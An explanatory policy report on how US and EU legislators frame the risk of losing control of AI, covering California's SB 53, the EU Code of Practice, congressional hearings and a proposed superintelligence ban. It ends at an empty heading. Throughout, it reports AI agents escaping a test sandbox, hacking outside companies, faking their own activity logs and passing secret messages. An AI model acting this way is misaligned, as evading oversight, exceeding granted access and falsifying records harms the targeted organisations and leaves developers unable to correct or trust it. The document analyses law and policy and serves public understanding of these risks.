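# How legislators have framed the risk of losing control of AI, and whether the framing changes law

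## What loss of control means in law, and what a frame can change

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its developers or users intend and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Legislators began to discuss the idea seriously in 2023. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its software agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some legislators began to speak of "rogue" AI as something that had already happened. It is hard to establish whether this talk changed what legislators enacted, because a legislature can spend a year on a danger and pass nothing, or pass a law that names the danger but turns out not to cover it when it occurs.

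### Degrees of lost control

The everyday sense of the phrase covers a lot of ground. A program that does the wrong thing until someone notices and switches it off has been out of control for a few minutes, and so has an imagined system that nobody on Earth can ever switch off. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort such cases in their *Loss of Control Playbook* by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They end up with three degrees:

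- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the economic damage at which US agencies start to speak of a national-level event.
- *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as anything can be, human extinction being the example they give.

The paper acknowledges that its boundaries are rough, and it uses economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence when plotting 12 scenarios from the literature. Still, the scale is useful for reading political speech, where the word "rogue" can equally describe a deviation or an extinction. A break-in at one company's servers would presumably count as a deviation.

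Stix and colleagues point out that several official definitions, including the one in the International AI Safety Report, treat control as lost only when there is no clear path to regaining it, while others leave open the possibility of recovery. The broadest definition that they quote comes from a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, under which any one of several behaviours is enough, including acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting shutdown mechanisms. Read literally, this definition would cover a chatbot that ignores a request to answer in French. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will encourage false alarms, and that nobody will recognise a real warning when it comes.

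### The wording of two texts in force

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill's opening findings list loss of control, along with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, as a catastrophic risk that advanced AI could pose. The phrase appears once in the definitions, without explanation. Its significance depends on how it fits into two other terms.

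A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that what a developer does with such a model will "materially contribute" to harm on a large scale: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
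- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The Legislature exempted risks from information already public in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

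A "critical safety incident" is an event that a developer has to report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. (If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.) Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output), or their alteration or theft, if someone dies or is hurt as a result;
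- harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk becomes reality;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

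So if a model escapes its developer's control in California but hurts no one, the developer has nothing to report as loss of control. The exception for evaluations applies only to the deception item, and covers only tests designed to provoke deception. SB 53 also imposes duties that apply even if no one is hurt. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must address models that circumvent oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use.

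The European Union's wording is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted and companies sign voluntarily. The chairs of the drafting groups call it a tool for complying with the EU's binding AI Act, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that providers of such models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

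The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including misalignment with human intent, self-replication, deception, and resistance to having goals changed. The definition sets no threshold in deaths or money, but it still has limits, because signatories agree to interpret it, where it is in doubt, in light of how probable and severe the harm is.

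This definition governs what a company must examine in advance. A separate list sets out what it must report afterwards. That list does not name loss of control, but it does include serious cybersecurity breaches, which in the European Commission's text cover both cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. The company has five days to report such a breach after learning of its model's involvement, compared with two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. If a model refused a shutdown command but did no harm, the company would probably not have to report it in Brussels either, though the Code expects signatories to take account of near misses.

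The Hugging Face breach shows how much the wording of a law matters. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law's text shows why. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, which is one of the kinds of conduct listed under catastrophic risk, but that conduct counts only when the harm is on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars.

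The deception item looks like a closer call. The agents faked parts of their own activity logs during a test of hacking skill, which is arguably not a test "designed to elicit" deceit. (Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which is looser than the statute.) Anyone enforcing the duty would still have to show that the faked logs materially increased catastrophic risk, which would be difficult.

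Under the European Code, the same event appears to be a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days even if nobody was hurt. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. European law is less settled than the Code makes it look. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, and notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

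### What a frame is

Politicians talk about AI in frames rather than in technical thresholds such as 10^26 operations. A frame is a way of describing an issue that emphasises some aspects and leaves out others. According to a 1993 article by the communication scholar Robert Entman, which most later work on framing cites, a frame can define a problem, identify a cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy.

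One sentence from a September 2026 joint statement has all four. Three state legislators who had each written an AI safety law (Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois) wrote that the frontier labs have "the moral responsibility to take extraordinary action" on "the challenges they have set in motion", as reported in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

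The problem is the "challenges", which elsewhere in the statement means models "going rogue" and putting essential systems at risk. The cause is the labs that set it all in motion, rather than criminals or a foreign government. The judgement is explicit. The remedy is extraordinary action, by which the three meant an agreement among the companies on the pace of development, verified by third parties. They added that they did not see this as a replacement for government action. Even so, in this sentence they ask only the companies to act, so a listener could be fully convinced and still have no bill to vote for.

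Others described the same breach differently and drew different conclusions about the law. Ro Khanna, a California congressman, told Mission Local that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching a goal, was the exact cause of the incident, and that a federal AI Safety Institute should regulate it. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That statement implicitly frames the breach as a cybersecurity incident that happened to involve an AI company, and under that framing nothing is missing from the law.

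A frame could change which committee hears the bill, which agency gets the power, and whether the duty falls on the developer, the user or nobody. A frame can also be much broader than the legal text. A press release on Wiener's California Senate website listed "loss of model control" among the incidents that SB 53 would make companies report. The enacted law adds "causing death or bodily injury", and in most real cases that condition determines whether a company must report.

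### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have studied for decades why legislators suddenly take up a problem they had ignored. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, describes three mostly separate streams: problems that people want solved; proposals that specialists have been refining, often for years; and politics, meaning elections, public mood and who holds office. A *policy window* is a short period in which the three come together and an advocate can attach a ready proposal to a problem that has suddenly drawn wide attention. The window closes when attention moves on, key people leave, or legislators feel they have done something.

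A crisis can open a policy window. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a *focusing event* more strictly, as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, concentrates that harm in a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at practically the same time. The last condition matters because insiders who hear first have a chance to settle what the event was about before others do.

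The breach meets most of this definition, with one complication in Europe. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that similar shocks led to quite different amounts of policy debate. Much of the difference depended on whether an organised group had a proposal ready. If Kingdon is right that solutions usually exist before the crisis does, then an AI bill that appears three weeks after an incident may well have been drafted before it, and its date is little evidence of where its contents came from.

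### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Claims that a frame or an incident "worked" tend to slide between four different results:

- *Attention*: legislators hold hearings, give speeches, write letters and commission reports on the risk.
- *Introduction*: a member files a bill.
- *Wording*: the text of a bill or law mentions loss of control, and attaches particular conditions to it.
- *Enactment*: the bill becomes law.

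Evidence that a frame changed one of these is weak evidence that it changed the next. Paying attention to an issue takes little effort, and it can substitute for legislation as easily as lead to it. Introducing a bill takes only a little more effort, since any member of Congress can file one, and only a few in every hundred become law. Members who file an AI bill after an incident may also have cared about AI before it.

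A count of bills that mention loss of control would miss changes to their wording, which mostly happen out of public view. When one California Assembly committee analysed SB 53, the bill defined a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The enacted version uses a broader threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. But most of the amendments listed in a later California Assembly analysis narrow definitions or add exemptions.

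Enactment can also mislead, because a law may predate the event that seems to explain it. SB 53 includes loss of control in its text, but it became law on 29 September 2025, some ten months before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot explain that wording. The breach could still affect future wording. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked for an amendment on monitoring models, during training or evaluation, for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. These are proposals, so this report counts them as attention.

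### How a US bill moves

Most proposals that fail do so during the legislative process. A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to a committee with authority over the subject. Most bills go no further because the committee chair never schedules them. If the chair does schedule a bill, the committee may hold hearings, which draw attention to the bill but don't advance it. It may then hold a *markup*, a session in which members amend the text line by line and vote on whether to send it on.

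A bill needs only a simple majority to pass on the House floor. The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but its rules let members prolong debate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. In practice a contested bill needs 60 votes, which neither party usually has alone. Uncontroversial bills can pass by unanimous consent, and certain budget bills need only a majority. To get round the 60-vote hurdle, sponsors of other bills often try to attach their text to something Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill. Both chambers must approve identical wording. The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

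State legislatures follow a similar path, generally without the 60-vote hurdle, and governors can also veto bills. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to keep a kill switch and undergo yearly outside audits. It had attention, a sponsor and strong wording, and it passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

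## How hearings, speeches and official reports have described the risk since 2023

In the year and a half before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI". At the time, no one could cite a case of an AI escaping. By September 2026, when a different subcommittee questioned witnesses about "rogue" AI agents, senators were discussing things that companies had admitted. The vocabulary changed over that period, though less sharply than the headlines suggest, and most legislators spent most of their time discussing other subjects.

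### The "Oversight of AI" series, 2023–2024

The series began in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He said his worst fear was that he and others developing AI would "cause significant harm to the world", which he thought "could happen a lot of different ways". This warning was broad enough to cover both a machine that nobody can switch off and a flood of fake news. The subcommittee's chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, thought "superhuman AI" might be only "a couple of years away".

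Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes both men in a thematic analysis of the whole series, which included 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. A thematic analysis sorts passages by the ideas that recur in them. Leach coded whole statements, mostly about three lines long, and wrote memos along the way about which understandings of AI the people in these hearings share. The method suits a search for shared assumptions, but it doesn't measure how often each one appears. Leach also describes no check by a second coder, so another reader might have found different themes.

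She found three shared assumptions. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman hoped that future tools would help with climate change and cancer, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed cancer cures among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's caveat. Leach argues that senators often dropped the industry's qualifications in this way.

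Participants also treated AI as inevitable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told the third hearing that the "genie is already out of the bottle". Leach presents this as an industry idea that senators took up, but in her example a senator spoke first, since Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing. She also seems to read too much into Blumenthal's remark about a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", which she takes as unwillingness to consider slowing the technology down. He went on to compare the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers, which sounds more like a case for rules.

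Leach calls the remaining assumption AI nationalism, the belief that American companies serve American values and that light regulation is the American way. Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese systems built to reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Such rules would leave a gap in dealing with loss of control. A rule about how banks or employers use AI would not cover a model that misbehaves during its developer's tests, before anyone has put it to use, as happened in the Hugging Face breach.

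Loss of control is not among the three assumptions, but some witnesses may still have raised it. Leach was looking for agreement, so a warning that only some witnesses gave would not have counted. Two witnesses at the second hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Leach quotes only one passage of Russell's testimony, his estimate that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Her own complaint is that talk of future marvels crowded out harms that AI already does, such as discrimination and energy use.

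The witness list supports Leach on one point. Eight of the 21 witnesses came directly from technology companies, and five more had current or past ties to the industry. (Her text counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, which doesn't match her appendix.) The others were mostly academics and media representatives, along with one state official. Nobody represented a trade union, a consumer group, a civil rights organisation or a body that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The list records only who testified, so we can't tell from it whether the subcommittee invited people from these groups and they declined.

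### One minute in September 2025

A year after the series ended, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and government innovation met for 78 minutes to discuss the future of AI. The transcript, *Shaping Tomorrow* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2025), gives a fair idea of how loss of control could be raised and then dropped.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, testified that AI was beginning to help build its own successors. The chair, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, asked what the biggest concern would be once that process was under way. "That we lose control in some manner," Hammond replied, either over the AI systems themselves or through the spread of powerful capabilities that institutions could not adapt to. Mace described something that "can hack every system, every grid everywhere all at the same time".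 Hammond agreed there would be attacks on infrastructure and added the example of a high school student breaking into the school's computers. Mace mentioned medical records before her time ran out.

Within about a minute, the discussion had moved from machines that escape human control to people who use machines to break into computer systems. Better passwords and patches help against the student but do much less when a developer cannot correct its own model. Mace does not appear to have changed the subject on purpose. As chair of a cybersecurity subcommittee, she pictured the danger as hacking.

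Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, read out a passage from the 1960s in which the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design still better machines and so be the last invention people need ever make. Burlison stopped before the end of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He later asked how anyone could give values to an AI. Hammond called this "an unsolved problem" and said the open question was how to make autonomous systems follow human values reliably. Burlison then turned to data privacy.

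The Democrats' witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, said people like her were "far more skeptical" of human-level AI and of existential threats, because "we just do not know enough". She wanted Congress to deal with voice-cloning scams, biased lending and data privacy first. Jobs, electricity, chips and China took up most of the session. When Mace asked the three witnesses whether China was the greatest threat, none disagreed.

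Although Hammond had just described losing control of AI, he proposed mild remedies under which a developer could have carried on as before. When Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked which regulations he would support, Hammond named government monitoring of the most advanced models, research on how to control and interpret them, and protection of the American lead in AI hardware.

### From "existential" to "rogue"

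Lawmakers sounded more worried by the following spring, before the Hugging Face breach. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026), an article on the congressman's website, describes a roundtable on 16 April that "took a turn toward the existential". The concerns raised there varied widely. One member worried about federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots, and another about fake pornographic images. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because the model had reached its own moral conclusion. His example is a real loss-of-control scenario because the system would override the people it works for. At Mace's hearing seven months earlier, McGuire had mostly asked about energy and had said of the environmental harm, "I want to win".

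Cybersecurity had also become a standard way of talking about autonomous AI. At a House hearing in June 2026, one opening statement described AI agents as an "entirely new attack surface", according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. An attack surface is the set of points where an intruder can get into a system, so this description presents the agent as a weak spot that somebody else exploits. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), a Google executive's written statement for what seems to be the same hearing, gives the hearing's subject as how frontier models and agents were "Reshaping Cybersecurity".

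Legislators already feared losing control of AI, and had the technical vocabulary to discuss it, when OpenAI disclosed in July that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The disclosure let them describe something that had happened as well as something that might. About a week later Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, told a hearing that a model "broke out of the sandbox" (the sealed environment in which a developer runs tests) and attacked Hugging Face, according to a transcript from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). In her next sentence she returned to what AI "can" do, namely design viruses and toxins. She added that the country still had to compete.

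The word "rogue" was in use within days. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), from 23 July, puts it in inverted commas in the headline but not in the first sentence. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) summarises a 6 August interview in which Lieu, a California Democrat, argued for a bill he had co-written by pointing out that AI models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies. Lieu could cite events in the news, whereas a senator who wanted rules in 2023 had to rely on a forecast.

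Legislators still use "existential" alongside "rogue". In September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into the breach with a letter to Altman. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he cited expert warnings of "existential risks", including a claim by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. In the same letter he asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?", as Kapko reported for the news site CyberScoop. There he was referring to the hacking of banks, utilities and other critical infrastructure.

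Hawley began with a much larger disaster than he ended with. In the terms Stix and colleagues use, he moved from strict loss of control to bounded loss of control, or perhaps only a deviation. The smaller disaster is much easier to write law about because, unlike extinction, it leaves someone who can sue, such as a bank that a company's agent has shut down.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

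Hawley took up liability again three weeks later, at a hearing on the national security risks of attacks by AI agents. He held it in the Senate subcommittee he chairs, which covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. The venue does not show that the Senate now saw AI as a disaster risk, because a chair can hold hearings only in his own subcommittee.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) lists five witnesses:

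- Chris Painter, president of METR, and Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, whose organisations test AI models for dangerous behaviour;
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University;
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems from hackers;
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Nobody from an AI developer testified. Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. At the first hearing in 2023, two of the three witnesses were company executives, so senators heard about the danger largely from AI developers. This time outside testers and a lawyer described it, and their suggestions were more specific. Hobbhahn, for example, wanted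 the law to require evaluators inside companies while they develop models and use them internally. He also wanted developers to preserve each agent's "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works, so that investigators could reconstruct what it did and why.

Hawley argued that AI agents are "a product". If a company recklessly makes one that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". He used the word "rogue", which also appeared in headlines, to draw attention to the problem, but he held the manufacturer responsible even though the word suggests that the agent is the culprit.

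The day before, he had announced a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. In his September letter, he also used the word "reckless" to describe OpenAI's failure to act more drastically once its researchers knew what the agents were doing. His description of the incident therefore closely matches his proposed legal test, and someone who accepts the description has already accepted most of the test.

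Recklessness is hard to prove, though, because it generally requires showing that someone knew of a serious risk and went ahead regardless, and the evidence is usually in the company's own files. Ohm encouraged Congress to go further and make developers strictly liable, so that a victim would need to show only that the system caused the damage, however careful the developer was. Supporters of strict liability argue that the company is best placed to prevent the harm and earns the profit. Critics usually object that a careful developer pays as much as a careless one, which may drive out small firms without making anything safer.

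Ohm also thought existing law could help. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices, and state courts can apply tort law, under which people sue for injuries, to new situations. He was more doubtful about criminal law. Hacking offences often require prosecutors to prove intent, and legislators wrote that standard for human perpetrators. If an AI agent breaks into a server that no employee told it to attack, it is hard to find a person who intended the crime.

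Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans stayed closer to President Trump, who favoured holding back on regulation to compete with China. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged "the fears that come along" with AI, but said America must not fall behind. Ashley Moody of Florida was the exception, asking about incident reporting as well as fraud and harm to children. Among the Democrats, Andy Kim of New Jersey saw a "growing understanding" that voluntary commitments would not be enough. His fellow Democrat Blumenthal promoted a bill he had sponsored with Hawley, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks including loss of control.

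The belief in a race with China that Leach found in 2023 evidently persisted after the breach. Hawley saw the breach as new evidence that companies should face liability, while a senator already worried about China could see it as new evidence that AI is powerful and that the United States should have the best AI.

### How much of the talk concerns control

Hearings about rogue AI mention it often because it is their topic, so they are weak evidence of how much attention legislators give it overall. Two studies from 2026 provide a better estimate, though the conclusions they support are limited.

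In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, given between January 2023 and April 2026. A deliberately broad search for AI and automation terms matched 1.06% of the speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. These percentages are a rough upper limit on the share of speeches about losing control of AI, since that is only one part of the debate on AI.

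Chueri and Törnberg then kept only the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. They used a language model to code whether each speech described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and checked the results against 728 human judgements. In an exploratory step, they grouped the threats by topic. Job displacement and income insecurity made up 53.1% of threat content, followed by workplace control (19.5%), fear of falling behind in the AI economy (14.8%) and skills gaps (12.5%).

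The researchers selected speeches about work, so the prominence of jobs in these figures doesn't mean that legislators care little about losing control of AI. The four topics make up practically the whole category, and all of them concern work. A speech about an AI that nobody can shut down would normally be among the roughly 14,000 that the researchers set aside. They also used only floor debates in lower houses, so the data exclude the Senate and committee hearings described above, and the data stop three months before the breach. The 53.1% therefore can't show how common loss of control was as a theme, or whether it became more common after July 2026.

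Chueri and Törnberg found that speakers who described AI as a threat to work leaned strongly towards regulation and restriction, while those who described it as an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted to promote its adoption. They claim only an association between framing and policy preferences. The framing may not cause the preference, because a politician who already wants to regulate has every reason to talk about threats.

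The other study, *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), analysed reports from 18 US state AI committees, dated 2020 to 2025. In each of nine policy areas, it gave a report no points for leaving out the benefits of AI, one for mentioning them in passing and two for discussing them properly. It scored risks the same way. Benefits scored higher than risks. On government services, the reports together scored 30 out of a possible 36 for benefits and 21 for risks, and on health they scored 23 and 17. None of them mentioned a risk in agriculture.

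Migineishvili and colleagues also compared the 18 state reports with 65 documents from a research database of AI risks. Of those documents, 48% mention AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, while none of the state reports do. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appear in 57% of the documents and in about three of the reports. The comparison is lopsided, as the researchers acknowledge, because the database consists of papers that set out to classify risks, while many of the committees had been asked how their state could use AI or profit from it. Several committees did recommend keeping a human involved in automated decisions, which is a much more everyday kind of control than control over AI with its own goals.

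The zero is still striking, but it doesn't show whether the members had considered the risk and dismissed it, thought it was a federal matter, or never heard of it. It doesn't measure opinion after the breach. It also doesn't predict legislation very well. One of the 18 reports came from California in 2023, and two years later the state's legislature wrote loss of control into SB 53.

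## The case for banning or pausing AI that humans cannot control

California's SB 53 lets a developer build what it likes, as long as it publishes its plans and reports serious harm. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want Congress to make developers of advanced AI stop until a new federal department has written safety rules. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also permanently ban building superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

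### Why developers should carry the burden of proof

In a press release from his office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders says the heads of the major AI companies openly admit that they "do not fully understand the technology" and are losing control of it. He concludes that letting them build even more advanced products would be "irresponsible".

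The release, dated 3 September 2026, supports this with the summer's incidents. It says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own in July and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages (one read "We should obey collective"), and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The trade news site MeriTalk adds that OpenAI's system got into four services besides Hugging Face. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company after an error in setting up a test gave it internet access.

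These incidents are good evidence that leading companies failed to contain their current systems. They are weaker evidence that nobody could, because a more careful company can avoid setting up a test wrongly. The Act is also aimed at something much worse, a permanent loss of control, which Stix and colleagues call strict loss of control. To argue from a break-in to that outcome, Sanders and Casar need the further premise that control becomes harder as systems become more capable. Casar more or less assumes this when he says that AI has gone in four years from the first ChatGPT to models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled".

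The other part of the argument is that the harm could be irreversible. Sanders compares the companies to a driver racing towards a cliff, who should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator. If Congress pauses AI and the danger was exaggerated, people get new medicines and software some years late, but if it does nothing and the danger is real, nobody may be left to correct the mistake. Sanders therefore doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is likely, only that developers can't rule it out. A pause would also harm people, including patients whom those medicines would have saved, but a country that regrets a pause can end it.

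On 25 March 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, Sanders introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The U.S. Senate (2026) referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. A draft from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quotes an appeal by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably. The appeal also asks for "strong public buy-in". Under that standard, developers would have to convince scientists that a system was safe, rather than regulators having to prove it dangerous.

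Casar makes the same point by comparing AI with other industries. He calls advanced AI "less regulated than the average food truck", and says that leaving companies to make voluntary commitments according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The comparison is partly fair. A drug company has to run trials before it sells a medicine, but regulators and companies broadly agree on what a successful trial looks like. No comparable test exists for whether people will be able to control an AI system much more capable than today's. It may therefore be impossible for any developer to meet a demand for proof, and Sanders and Casar would presumably answer that nobody should then build the system.

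The two sponsors also argue that the companies have already accepted the principle. Their September release quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely, along with a similar pledge that Anthropic made in 2023. The sponsors say none of the companies has taken "meaningful steps" to keep these promises, and they present the Act as a way to enforce them. But the companies promised to stop when they judged the danger too great, and the Act would go further by giving that decision to the government.

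### What the Act would do

Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, before it had a number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reports often date it to 3 September, when they only announced "forthcoming" legislation and published a one-page summary.

Sanders and Casar changed their description of superintelligence in those 20 days. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The release of 23 September, available in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". A system that only matches people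 at many tasks fits the earlier wording but not the later one. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Both are sponsors' summaries, and a court would apply the definitions in the bill itself.

The bill also has a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", as Roll Call reports. It includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey from November, gives a different set of criteria:

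- the ability to speed up AI research and development;
- the capacity to get into secured digital or physical systems without authorisation;
- the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

The firm treats these as part of the definition of superintelligence. They look more like further precursors, because a system could have any one of them and still be worse than people at most things. The distinction affects what happens to a model, because in the sponsors' September releases the new department supervises the "destruction" of superintelligence but only the "removal" of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. A company whose model showed a precursor might therefore be able to keep the model if it removed the capability.

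The Act would ban superintelligence permanently unless Congress repealed it, and its sponsors name no condition for lifting the ban. The Act is therefore stricter than the appeal by Hinton and Bengio, which calls for a prohibition that would end once scientists and the public were satisfied.

The pause on other advanced AI would last until a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before releasing a system publicly. The sponsors' releases don't include a threshold for "advanced" AI. The length of the pause would depend on whoever ran the department, so a president could shorten it by quickly approving weak rules or extend it by taking longer over them.

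An individual who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of its charter. The Act would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls to stop others from building it, but the domestic pause would not require a treaty.

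Crowell & Moring report that Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in both houses, with Ro Khanna as a co-sponsor. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Sanders and Casar wanted the Act to be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers in November. Democrats won both, but the president can still veto a bill, and many Democrats have never supported a pause.

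### Khanna's bill and El-Sayed's framework

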